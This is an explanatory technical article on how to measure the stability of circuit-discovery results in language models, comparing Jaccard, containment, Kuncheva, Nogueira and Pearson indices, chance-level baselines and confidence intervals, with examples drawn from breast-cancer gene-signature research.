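*Circuit Condensation* shows how much differences in circuit size can lower J. The paper fine-tunes a model while pruning edges, to concentrate a behaviour in as few edges as possible, and repeats this with three random seeds. On IOI, the median J between seeds was 0.53 but the median containment was 0.93, so the smaller circuit was usually almost a subset of the larger. In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits ranged from 8 to 267 edges, so J between the smallest and largest could be at most 0.03. On a copying task, where sizes varied less, J was 0.83 and containment was 0.95.

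One can also compute containment in each direction by dividing r by $k_1$ and then by $k_2$. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this because J is symmetric and so can't show which circuit includes the other. In the four larger Pythia models, rare-token circuits contained a larger share of the common-token circuits' edges than vice versa, as one would expect since the rare-token circuits were larger.

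Containment is no substitute for J, because a run can score well just by keeping many edges. The full model contains every circuit, and a 10,000-edge circuit in GPT-2 small contains, on average, 31% of a random set of edges. It is best to report both measures along with the circuit sizes. Containment can sometimes rule out nesting as the explanation for a low J. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared a circuit for a whole task with circuits for single prompts and found an average J of about 0.3 and containment of 30–50%. Equal-sized circuits with a J of 0.3 share 46% of their edges, so unequal size explains little of the low J.

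Differences in circuit size may explain much of the low overlap in Mahale's study. The median pair of circuits had a J of only 0.04, which Mahale takes as evidence that the circuits are nearly disjoint. But the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and the published counts at each size imply that in 47% of the pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. None of those pairs could have scored above 0.04, even if the larger circuit had contained every edge of the smaller one. Mahale warns that circuit size distorted three of the study's other pooled statistics, and it seems to have lowered the median J too.

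Geneticists have had the same problem. In *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology*, Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018) tested published gene lists for over-represented biological functions, using both the reference catalogue from around the time of publication and the 2018 version. The average number of functions found per list rose from 21 to 110, which forced down J between the two results. Some scores as low as 0.01 were still statistically significant compared with those of unrelated gene lists.

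### Very small circuits

Two circuits of size k can share anywhere from 0 to k components, so J has only k + 1 possible values. For three-edge circuits, these are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. If two circuits are identical, replacing one edge in one of them lowers J from 1 to 0.5 when they have three edges, but only to 0.99 when they have 200.

Circuits this small do occur. Méloux and colleagues searched for IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven combinations of settings, and compared each result with a median circuit of six edges. Four of the comparisons, with the number of shared edges worked out from the scores, were:

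| Edges in the circuit | Edges shared with the median circuit | J |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.07 |

The first three circuits have the same overlap and differ only in size. The last would have scored 0.15 if it had shared one more edge. At this scale, a reader learns more from a list of the edges than from the index.

### Vital and marginal components

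The Jaccard index gives every component the same weight. Two 200-edge circuits that share 178 edges score 0.8 whether the 22 unshared edges in each are its weakest or include its main route to the output.

The unstable edges tend to be weak. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC's selections with a ranking of all edges by EAP-IG score. Edges that ACDC selected in all five token-frequency conditions had a median rank of 0.39 to 0.50 times the circuit's size, well inside the top k. For edges selected in only one condition, the median was 1.1 to 3.3 times the circuit's size, so EAP-IG would have left most of them out. J can therefore be low even when circuits agree well on the edges that matter most. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results and suggest that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

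One such measure adds up the smaller of each edge's two scores and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_e \min(s_e, s'_e)}{\sum_e \max(s_e, s'_e)}$$

where $s_e$ and $s'_e$ are the sizes of edge e's average scores in the two runs. In the earlier example of four edges scored on two slightly different samples, the top-two circuits have a J of 0.33, but $J_w$ is 0.94, because the scores hardly moved. This measures the stability of the scores, though, and what researchers publish and interpret is usually the circuit. It is also only as good as the scores, and fast approximations such as EAP can get those badly wrong.

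J also counts near-equivalent components as different. If one run selects a head and another selects a backup head that does the same job, J drops by as much as if the second head were irrelevant. *A Multicriteria Approach to Find Predictive and Sparse Models* describes an index that gives partial credit when two gene lists contain different but highly correlated genes. A version for circuits would need a test of whether one head can replace another.

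### What the mean leaves out

Suppose ten runs produce only two circuits, five times each, and the two have no components in common. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 have a Jaccard index of 1 and 25 have an index of 0, so the mean is 0.44. Ten runs in which each circuit shares about 62% of its components with every other would have the same mean. The same mean can therefore come from runs that suggest two distinct, perfectly repeatable circuits or from runs that suggest a single noisy one.

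Results with similar mean Jaccard indices can differ in how much the index varies across pairs. When Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped the prompts for Llama-3.2-1B, the mean J was 0.42 on greater-than and 0.39 on IOI. The standard deviation across pairs was 0.08 on greater-than, so most pairs were close to the mean. On IOI it was 0.33, with pairs spread over much of the scale.

In GPT-2 small, some of the distributions of pairwise scores had more than one peak. Méloux and colleagues note that several distinct circuits could produce this pattern, but so could a few borderline edges. If the circuits are very small, the gaps between possible values of J can also create peaks. A histogram of the pairwise scores is enough to show that the mean is a poor summary, but identifying which runs belong together requires the full matrix of pairs.

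Rai and colleagues report the minimum and maximum Jaccard index along with each mean. Where they compared three or more variants of a task, the lowest index for any pair was typically only 0.07 below the mean, so the mean was a fair summary. The largest gap was 0.19. Wu and colleagues had evidence that different templates engage different circuits, so they computed the index separately for each template and at matched numbers of edges. Pooling the templates would have mixed real differences between circuits with sampling noise.

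## How do chance-corrected stability indices work?

### Breast-cancer signatures with few genes in common

In the early 2000s, several research groups measured the activity of thousands of genes in breast tumours and published lists, called signatures, of genes whose activity predicted how patients would fare. One of the best known, from van 't Veer and colleagues in 2002, has 70 genes. The signatures predicted well but had few genes in common. One group listed 456 genes and another 231, and only 17 were on both.

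The groups had studied different patients with different equipment and analyses, and any of these differences could explain the mismatch. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed them by applying van 't Veer's method repeatedly to van 't Veer's own data. The data covered 96 patients and, after filtering, 5,852 genes. Each time, they drew 77 patients, ranked the genes by how strongly their activity correlated with the outcome, and kept the top 70. Any two draws had at least 58 patients in common, but the lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When they drew the 77 patients with replacement, to imitate independent groups, the average fell to 12.2. This imitation is rough, because each draw contains only about 53 different patients, which makes the lists noisier, and any two draws still share some patients, which makes the lists more alike.

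The cause was that many genes were nearly tied, like edges B and C in the earlier example. The outcome was related to 1,234 genes, and the strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5. A typical gene's correlation changed by about 0.1 from one sample of 77 to another, which was enough to move the gene hundreds of places up or down the ranking.

Ein-Dor and her co-authors also built classifiers from lower-ranked genes, using those ranked 71 to 140, 141 to 210 and so on. Seven of these classifiers predicted as well as the one built from the top 70, including one that used genes ranked 701 to 770. When they repeated this with 1,000 different training sets, at least one lower-ranked group did as well as the top 70 or better in more than 70% of them.

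Adding patients would increase the overlap between gene lists, but slowly. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, estimated that two lists would share half their genes only if each study had several thousand patients. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* tested smaller sample sizes using a pool of 1,372 samples. Top-100 lists shared 1.3% of their genes when each came from 100 samples and 16.6% when each came from 600. Even 16.6% is probably an overestimate, because two random sets of 600 from that pool share about 262 samples.

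Signatures with different genes tended to agree about individual patients. *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer* compared five predictors and found significant agreement among four. Two that were entering clinical use classified 77–81% of patients the same way. This suggests that the signatures reflected the same biology through different genes.

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, showed that a signature's success is weak evidence about its particular genes. They compared each of 47 published signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes, mainly using survival data from 295 patients. Of the published signatures, 28 were not significantly better than random ones, and 11 were worse than the median random one. A signature of how laughing after a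 meal affects blood cells was significantly associated with survival, as were over 90% of random sets of more than 100 genes.

The main reason was cell division. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and the activity of 58% of the measured genes correlated with an index of how many cells were dividing. Once Venet and colleagues adjusted for this index, most of the association with survival disappeared, for published and random signatures alike. A signature could still be useful to a doctor, but researchers had often taken its success as evidence that its genes, or the process they came from, drove the disease. The success of random genes undermines that argument.

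Anyone who wants to interpret the genes themselves therefore needs to know whether the same ones would be selected again. Overlap should be compared with the overlap between random sets, much as Venet and colleagues compared prediction with that of random sets, and a chance-corrected index includes this comparison in the score.

### The Kuncheva index

Kuncheva proposed the most widely used correction in 2007, in work on pattern recognition. It compares two sets of the same size k, selected from p candidates, and has the general form

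$$\frac{\text{observed overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}{\text{maximum overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}$$

The observed overlap is r. The maximum is k, when the sets are identical. The expected overlap is k²/p, the average for two random selections. Substituting these values, and then multiplying top and bottom by p, gives

$$K = \frac{r - k^2/p}{k - k^2/p} = \frac{rp - k^2}{k(p-k)}$$

K is 1 for identical circuits and averages 0 for random ones. A score of 0.5 means the overlap is halfway between its chance level and its maximum. A negative score means the circuits share less than random ones would. K reaches −1 only when each circuit contains exactly half the candidates and they share none. Two 20-head circuits in GPT-2 small with no heads in common score −0.16. For M runs, the score is the average of K over all pairs of circuits.

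Jaccard and Kuncheva can rank the same results in opposite orders. Suppose one method selects 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in each run, and another selects 100:

| | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads shared (r) | 10 | 80 |
| Heads expected by chance | 2.8 | 69.4 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Kuncheva | 0.42 | 0.35 |

By the Jaccard index, the 100-head circuits are twice as stable. But random circuits of that size would share 69.4 heads on average. The second method's circuits share 10.6 more than that, out of a possible 30.6 (35%), while the first method's share 7.2 more than chance, out of a possible 17.2 (42%). Jaccard is a reasonable measure of how similar two lists of heads are, but judging whether a method reliably picks out particular heads requires the correction, because a method can otherwise raise its score just by selecting more heads. Kuncheva showed this with ten random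 orderings of ten features. As the number of features kept from each ordering grew, the mean Jaccard index rose steadily, while the corrected index stayed near 0.

For sparse circuits, the correction makes almost no difference. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by k gives

$$K = \frac{r/k - k/p}{1 - k/p}$$

so when k/p is tiny, K is nearly the same as the shared fraction r/k. Two 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small that share 150 of its 32,491 edges have a K of 0.748 and a shared fraction of 0.75. Their Jaccard index is 0.60, but the gap between 0.60 and 0.75 is a difference of scale and has nothing to do with chance. Anyone who compares a Kuncheva score in one paper with a Jaccard score in another may see a difference in stability where there is none.

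Correcting for chance changes the stability scores of some circuits more than others, as the Pythia circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found with ACDC show. The mean Jaccard indices were 0.79 for Pythia-70m and 0.38 for Pythia-1.4b. If each model's circuits are equal in size, these correspond to shared fractions of about 0.88 and 0.55, which the correction lowers to about 0.83 and 0.54. The score for Pythia-70m falls more because its circuits contain nearly a third of the model's edges and so would overlap more by chance, but they are still clearly more stable.

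When k and p are fixed, K is a linear function of r, so the mean overlap gives the mean K exactly. The gene lists from Ein-Dor and colleagues have a mean K of 0.48 when the patient groups overlap heavily and 0.16 when the researchers draw patients with replacement. Two random lists of 70 genes would share less than one gene on average, so even the lower score reflects real agreement, although most of each list still changes.

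Unlike Jaccard, K depends on p, the number of candidates, and counting more candidates raises K. In the 100-head example, counting 1,000 candidates instead of 144 would raise K from 0.35 to 0.78 without any change in the circuits. The count should therefore exclude components the method could never have selected.

K also measures how much circuits agree, not how unlikely that agreement is. *A Critical Study on Stability Measures of Feature Selection* (2021) motivates the correction by pointing out that selecting the same eight features twice means more with 100 candidates than with ten. The probability of an exact match by chance is one in 45 with ten candidates and about one in 186 billion with 100, but K is 1 in both cases. When the circuits differ, K can be compared with its standard deviation for two random circuits, which is 1/√(p−1) for any k. With 144 heads this is 0.08, so a K of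 0.1 could easily be due to chance, but with 32,491 edges it is 0.006, so the same K could not be due to chance.

### Extensions that go wrong when sizes differ

Kuncheva's formula uses a single size $k$ for both circuits, so it can't compare the circuits of different sizes that ACDC and other threshold methods produce. The expected overlap is easy to adapt: for sizes $k_1$ and $k_2$, it is $k_1k_2/p$. The denominator is harder to adapt, and two attempts to replace it show why.

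Lustgarten and colleagues divided by the whole range that r can cover:

$$\frac{r - k_1k_2/p}{\min(k_1, k_2) - \max(0,\; k_1 + k_2 - p)}$$

The last term accounts for the components that two large circuits must share. However, identical circuits no longer score 1. If both contain the same k components, and k is at most half of p, the score is 1 − k/p. A method that selected the same 72 of 144 heads every time would score 0.5, as if it were only moderately stable. For 200 edges out of 32,491, the score would be 0.994, so this flaw matters mainly when circuits contain a large share of the candidates.

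Wald and colleagues divided the overlap's excess over chance by its largest possible value, min(k₁, k₂) − k₁k₂/p. Identical circuits then score 1, but so does any pair in which one circuit contains the other. Nogueira and colleagues demonstrate this with 100 runs, half of which select a set of features while the other half select the same set minus one. Wald's measure is 1 even though the runs differ. A circuit discovery method that returned ten edges in one run and 10,000 in the next would also score 1 if the ten were among the 10,000. The measure can also fall as low as 1 − p, which is −143 for 144 heads, so a single pair with a very low score could dominate an average.

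A related measure from gene research, nPOG (normalised percentage of overlapping genes), replaces min(k₁, k₂) in Wald's denominator with the size of one of the two lists. It can fall as low as Wald's index, and the score for a pair of lists depends on which one is used.

### The Nogueira index

By early 2018, Nogueira and her co-authors had found at least 15 stability measures in use. They listed five properties that a measure should have and found that none of the 15 had all five. The table shows each property alongside a measure that lacks it.

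| Property | Requirement | Lacking in |
|---|---|---|
| Fully defined | The measure works for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes | Kuncheva |
| Strict monotonicity | The score falls as the selection of individual components becomes more variable | Goh and Wong's measure, the average inclusion frequency, which depends only on how many components the runs select |
| Bounds | The score has fixed limits that do not depend on p or k | Wald |
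| Maximum | The score is at its maximum when all the sets are identical, and only then | Lustgarten |
| Correction for chance | The expected score for random selection is constant | Jaccard |

Nogueira and her co-authors present strict monotonicity as a definition of stability and accept that others could choose a different one. The other four properties are closer to conditions that must hold before scores can be compared at all.

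Their own index starts from the columns of the table of runs. Let $f_c$ be component c's inclusion frequency over M runs. The variance of its selection is

$$s_c^2 = \frac{M}{M-1} f_c (1 - f_c)$$

This is 0 if every run makes the same decision about the component, and it is largest if half the runs select it. The index averages the variance over all p candidates, divides by the value expected under random selection, and subtracts the result from 1. With $\bar{k}$ for the mean circuit size,

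$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_c s_c^2}{\frac{\bar{k}}{p}\left(1 - \frac{\bar{k}}{p}\right)}$$

The denominator is the variance of a coin flip that comes up "select" with probability $\bar{k}/p$. The index ranges from −1/(M−1) to 1, and its minimum approaches 0 as the number of runs, M, grows.

This looks unlike Kuncheva's formula, but Nogueira and her co-authors prove that the mean overlap between pairs of runs, $\bar{r}$, equals $\bar{k} - \sum_c s_c^2$. With this substitution the index becomes

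$$\hat\Phi = \frac{\bar{r} - \bar{k}^2/p}{\bar{k} - \bar{k}^2/p}$$

which is Kuncheva's formula with averages in place of r and k. When every run selects the same number of components, it equals the mean Kuncheva index exactly. It is also quicker to compute, because one pass through the table replaces a comparison of every pair, of which 100 runs have 4,950. In *How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection*, the authors give code that needs only a few lines.

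Suppose that a model has eight heads and that four runs select {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,2,3} and {1,3,5}.

| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion frequency | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The variances add up to 1, so their average over eight heads is 0.125. Under random selection, the average would be 3/8 × 5/8 = 0.234. The Nogueira index is therefore 1 − 0.125/0.234 = 0.467.

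The same result follows from the six pairs of runs. One pair shares all three heads, four share two and one shares a single head:

| Heads shared | Number of pairs | Jaccard | Kuncheva |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.067 |
| Mean | | 0.533 | 0.467 |

Two random three-head circuits would share 1.125 heads on average, so the pair that shares one head scores slightly below 0 on the Kuncheva index. The same pair scores 0.2 on the Jaccard index, which doesn't correct for chance.

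The Nogueira index is equal to Fleiss' kappa, an older measure that medical researchers use to assess how far several doctors agree when they sort the same patients into categories. Here each run is a doctor, each component is a patient, and the categories are "in the circuit" and "not in the circuit". In the example, an average pair of runs makes the same decision about 75% of the heads. Random runs of that size would agree on 53%, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), which is again 0.47. Without the correction, agreement on what to leave out would dominate the score. Two 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small with no edges in common would still agree on about 98.8% of the model's edges, because both leave those edges out.

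(The same medical literature supplies verbal labels for kappa, such as "excellent" above 0.75, but these are conventions.)

A stability index is useful alongside a measure of performance because it can distinguish between settings of a method that have the same error rate. Nogueira and colleagues showed this with artificial data containing 50 relevant features, which were strongly correlated with one another, and 50 irrelevant ones. They ran a feature-selecting regression method on 100 bootstrap samples. Two settings of the method both misclassified 14% of cases, but one had a stability of 0.34 and the other 0.98. With the stable setting, the method selected all 50 relevant features every time and rarely selected irrelevant ones. High stability doesn't guarantee correct selection, since a method that always made the same mistake would score 1.

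Researchers in other fields have adopted the index. The microbiome study *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* uses it because it was the only one with all five properties.

### Confidence intervals and tests

A stability score is an estimate from a limited number of runs, and it can be badly off. In *BIMS-GA*, Saeheaw (2026) ran a randomised search for a panel of 20 genes, out of 300 candidates, with ten random seeds. The mean Jaccard index was 0.804, higher than for any competing method, but it was 0.521 in a second block of seeds.

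The link with Fleiss' kappa gives the Nogueira index an approximate confidence interval, because statisticians had already worked out how kappa varies from sample to sample. When all the runs select k components, the calculation is short. For each run, add up the inclusion frequencies of the components it selected, and divide by k(1 − k/p). Call the result $a_i$ for run i, and $\bar{a}$ the average over runs. The variance of the index is then approximately

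$$v = \frac{4}{M^2} \sum_{i=1}^{M} (a_i - \bar{a})^2$$

and the 95% confidence interval is $\hat\Phi \pm 1.96\sqrt{v}$. (If the sizes differ, $a_i$ has further terms that depend on each run's size.) A run has a high $a_i$ if it selected what most other runs selected. The interval is wide when some runs are typical and others are not, because the score then depends heavily on which runs one happened to get.

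In the eight-head example, the inclusion frequencies of the selected heads add up to 2.5 for each of the two runs that selected {1,2,3} and 2.0 for each of the other two. Dividing by 3 × 5/8 gives 1.33 and 1.07, so v is 0.018 and the interval runs from 0.21 to 0.73. Four runs are far too few for the approximation to be reliable, but the interval's width is a fair indication of how little they establish.

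In simulations by Nogueira and colleagues with 100 runs and 100 features, the 95% intervals contained the true stability 93.8% to 94.3% of the time. The intervals assume that the runs are independent draws, so if every run is a bootstrap resample of one set of prompts, the intervals don't show how the score would change with new prompts.

The same variance makes it possible to test whether two methods are equally stable. With $\hat\Phi_1$ and $\hat\Phi_2$ for their scores and $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the variances, one computes

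$$T = \frac{\hat\Phi_2 - \hat\Phi_1}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

and rejects equal stability at the 5% level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. To test whether stability exceeds some fixed value, one puts that value in place of $\hat\Phi_1$, drops $v_1$ and rejects if T is above 1.64.

Nogueira and colleagues used the test to compare LASSO, a standard regression method that selects features, with a version that keeps only the features LASSO selects often across random half-samples. This version had higher average stability on all four data sets at every setting they tried, but on two of them the difference was not significant at some settings because the intervals were so wide.

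Adding the variances assumes that the two sets of runs are independent. Circuit researchers would more naturally run two methods, say EAP and EAP-IG, on the same samples of prompts. If an unusual sample shifts both methods' scores in the same direction, the true variance of the difference is smaller than $v_1 + v_2$, and the test will miss some real differences. One could instead resample the runs in matched pairs and recompute the difference each time.

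### Criticism of the Nogueira index

*A Critical Study on Stability Measures of Feature Selection* reports that "Nogueira's measure" can score 1 when one set is contained in another but not equal to it. This is true of the formula in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection with Applications to Ensemble Methods* (Nogueira and Brown, 2015), but not of the 2018 index. The 2015 formula compares two sets at a time and divides the excess over chance by the largest absolute value it could take. A nested pair scores 1 whenever the larger set contains no more than half the candidates, as nearly all edge circuits do. The 2018 index reaches 1 only if every component has zero variance, and a component in one set but not the other has positive variance. The critical study appeared in 2021 but calls the 2015 measure the most recent, so it is worth checking which one "Nogueira's measure" refers to.

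The paper also objects that the 2015 measure doesn't always reach −1 for sets with nothing in common. The same is true of Kuncheva's index, but this hardly matters in practice because few studies need to measure how far agreement between circuits falls below chance.

The 2018 index does have a weakness with sets of different sizes, however, and it is in the correction for chance. Suppose that one run selects 20 of 144 heads at random and another selects 100. They will share 20 × 100/144 = 13.9 heads on average. But the index uses the mean size, 60, and subtracts 60²/144 = 25. Random circuits of these sizes therefore have an average score of −0.32 instead of 0. In general, if V is the variance of the circuit sizes across the runs, the average score under random selection is

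$$-\frac{V}{(M-1)\,\bar{k}\,(p - \bar{k})}$$

The published proof that this average is 0 treats the runs as draws from a single distribution, although the paper's model of random selection fixes the number of features each run selects. In the paper's own small example, there are three features and two runs, one selecting a single feature and the other selecting two. Of the nine equally likely outcomes, six score 1/3 and three score −1, so the average is −1/9 rather than 0.

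The error is usually small. It shrinks as runs are added and disappears if all the circuits are the same size. With ten runs, five selecting 20 heads and five selecting 100, the index averages −0.04 under random selection instead of 0. For two edge circuits of 100 and 500 edges in GPT-2 small, it averages −0.004. The error matters when there are few runs, the circuits differ greatly in size, and some contain a large share of the candidates.

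Pearson's correlation avoids the problem. If each circuit is a row of zeros and ones, the ordinary correlation between two rows is

$$\frac{r - k_1k_2/p}{\sqrt{k_1(1 - k_1/p)\;k_2(1 - k_2/p)}}$$

It averages exactly 0 for random circuits of any two sizes, is 1 only for identical ones, and equals Kuncheva's index when the sizes match. Nogueira and Brown recommended it in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection* (2016) because it had all the properties they then required. According to a note on the paper's web page, the 2018 article, which adds the interval and the tests, supersedes those results. For a single pair of circuits of very different sizes, the older recommendation still seems better.

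This table shows how the measures score four pairs of circuits. The last row gives averages, and the Jaccard value there is approximate.

| Pair | Jaccard | Lustgarten | Wald | Nogueira and Brown (2015) | Nogueira (2018) | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, 72 of 144 heads | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 edges inside 500, of 32,491 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 20 heads inside 100, of 144 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.44 | −0.14 | 0.27 |
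| Random, 20 and 100 of 144 heads | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 | 0 |

In the third row, the larger circuit contains every head of the smaller one, but the Nogueira index is negative. Someone who took 0 as the chance level would conclude that the two circuits agree less than random ones.

Another limitation is that the Nogueira index uses only the column averages. Take eight heads again, and suppose that four runs select {1,2}, {1,2}, {3,4} and {3,4}. These runs appear to find two distinct circuits, each twice. Now suppose that they instead select {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,3} and {2,4}, so that no circuit repeats. In both cases heads 1 to 4 each have an inclusion frequency of 0.5, so the Nogueira index is the same, 0.11. The mean Jaccard index is 0.33 in the first case and 0.22 in the second, but this difference doesn't show that the first case contains two repeated circuits. The confidence interval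 doesn't show it either. Every run is equally typical, so v is 0 and the interval has zero width, even though there are only four runs. For both indices, only the full matrix of pairwise scores can reveal the groups.

Like Jaccard, all these indices give no credit for similar components. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) found that indices that do give such credit produce very different scores.

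### Which index to use

The right choice depends mostly on whether the circuits have the same size and how many runs there are.

| Comparison | Index | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits of the same size | Kuncheva | k, p and r |
| Two circuits of very different sizes | Pearson's correlation | Both sizes, and containment |
| Many runs of equal or similar size | Nogueira, with its confidence interval | M, p and the mean size |
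| Many runs of very different sizes | Nogueira if the circuits are sparse, otherwise the mean Pearson correlation | The range of sizes |
| Two discovery methods | Nogueira, with the test of equal stability | Whether both methods used the same prompt samples |
| A new result and published Jaccard scores | Jaccard | k and p, so that readers can work out the chance level |
| Runs that may fall into distinct groups | The matrix of pairwise Jaccard or Kuncheva scores | How many runs are in each group |

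## What overlap should be expected at worst and at best?

Kuncheva's and Nogueira's indices assume that a random circuit is equally likely to contain any candidate. In practice, some components score highly on almost any task, so discovery methods select them more often. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits in five models for six tasks, from adding two-digit numbers to answering science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 attention heads and MLP blocks appeared in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the model's heads and blocks. One of the three heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the prompt is about.

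The overlap expected by chance can be much higher when circuits favour one type of component. Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and a 24-component circuit for an IOI prompt typically contains about 22 MLP blocks and 2 heads. Two random sets of 24 components would share 2.5 on average, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.05. If each random set had 22 MLP blocks and 2 heads, they would share about 22²/26 = 18.6 components, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.63. Kuncheva's index would still subtract only 2.5 for chance and score them at 0.75, so a method could get this score just by favouring MLP blocks.

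### Stricter floors

A better floor keeps whatever the circuits would have in common anyway and randomises the rest.

| Comparison | What it keeps | What a higher overlap would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of the same size | The number of components | The runs favour some components over others |
| Random sets matched by layer and type | Also the number of each type in each layer | The runs agree on particular components, not just on a type or region |
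| Connected random subgraphs | The size, and unbroken routes from input to output | The agreement is not a by-product of pruning |
| Circuits for a different task | Whatever the model and method favour on any input | Some of the agreement is specific to the task |

**Same size.** Hanna and colleagues test two circuits against this floor with the hypergeometric distribution. The probability that random sets of sizes $k_1$ and $k_2$ share exactly r of p components is

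$$\frac{\binom{k_1}{r}\binom{p-k_1}{k_2-r}}{\binom{p}{k_2}}$$

and adding this up for r and every larger value gives a p-value. If two 24-component circuits in Gemma-2-2B share 18 components, the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁵. Yet random sets with the usual mix of blocks and heads would share that many on average, so a tiny p-value here says very little.

This floor can still be useful when circuits cover most of a model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a pair of IOI circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.64 on nodes and 0.04 on edges. The circuits contain 68% and 73% of the nodes, so random node sets of those sizes would score 0.54.

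When Li and Subramani measure how much damage removing a circuit does, they compare it with random sets of the same size and component types. Such sets can also give a baseline for overlap, by averaging the overlap across many random pairs. For edges, each random set would have the same number of edges between each pair of layers as the circuit it is matched to, because circuits often cluster in one part of the model. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, Feldhus and colleagues found that the top 200 edges for one task lay mostly between layers 20 and 47.

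Matching can also be too strict. These models have one MLP block per layer, so a random set matched on both layer and type must contain the same MLP blocks as the real circuit. Only the attention heads could then raise the overlap above the floor. Matching within broader groups of layers avoids this.

Many methods prune dead-end edges, so every circuit they return includes at least one edge into the model's output. GPT-2 small has only 157 such edges. A random draw of 200 edges contains one of them on average, but 38% of draws contain none, and pruning those would leave nothing. One can build a fairer baseline of random connected subgraphs by starting at the output, repeatedly adding a random edge that leads into the existing subgraph, and pruning as usual.

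Suppose two 200-edge circuits each contain 20 randomly chosen edges into the output. On average they would share 2.5 of those edges, about twice what two unrestricted random circuits share in total, but their Jaccard index would still be about 0.01. Connectivity affects overlap more in small graphs, and it probably matters more for performance than for overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random subgraphs of the same size, and every circuit did better on the task than all 100. Some of the random subgraphs may have failed only because their routes were broken.

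Simulated floors also give a p-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which proposes testing explanations against random computation, counts the random results at least as high as the real one, adds 1, and divides by the total number of random results plus 1. If none of 100 random pairs reaches the observed overlap, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

**A different task.** None of these random sets reproduces everything that a model and method favour. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical quantities in the internal features of networks trained to solve physics equations. Shuffling a quantity's values across points in space and time sets too low a floor, because it destroys the quantity's smoothness, and every quantity passed. The paper instead requires a score above the 95th percentile of scores from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations.

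The equivalent for circuits is to run the same method on other tasks, and perhaps on a copy of the model with random weights. If circuits in the random copy overlap heavily, the overlap comes from the architecture or the method, since that copy has learned nothing.

The cross-task floor can be high. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG and kept the heads and blocks that appeared in at least half of a task's single-prompt circuits. The resulting circuits for different tasks had a mean Jaccard index of 0.56. When they compared EAP-IG with another attribution method on the same task, the index was only 0.23. The cross-task index also varied by model, and their counts imply about 0.8 in the two Gemma-2 models and 0.35 to 0.43 in the other three. A same-task overlap of 0.6 would therefore be well above the floor in Llama-3.2-3B but below it in Gemma-2-2B.

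The components shared between circuits of heads and blocks did affect accuracy. Disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, and circuits for different tasks barely overlapped unless the tasks were closely related. A modest overlap between neuron circuits can therefore be better evidence of a task-specific mechanism than a large overlap between circuits of heads and blocks.

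The result depends on the comparison task. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compared circuits for different ways of editing a string of symbols. Most pairs had a Jaccard index of 0.20 to 0.30 on nodes, but pairs among reversing, swapping and shifting had 0.36 to 0.42. Related tasks may share part of a mechanism, so a circuit isn't necessarily spurious if it overlaps as much with a related task's circuit as it does across equivalent inputs. It is safer to compare against several tasks, some of them unrelated, with the same k and sample size.

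### Weight-sparse models as a test case

Wu and colleagues found that ordinary models use different circuits for different templates, and asked whether sparse models would merge them. They used code models that another team had trained with most weights set to zero. One task is to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, and the other is to predict what follows "else" or "elif" in Python. The circuits contained about 5.2% of the edges, which gives a uniform chance level of 0.03. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between circuits for prompts from different templates.

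| Nonzero weights | Quotation marks | Else or elif |
|---|---|---|
| 14.8 million | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| 7.4 million | 0.307 | 0.382 |
| 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| 1.9 million | 0.320 | 0.411 |
| 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Ordinary models (two) | 0.369–0.375 | 0.393–0.416 |

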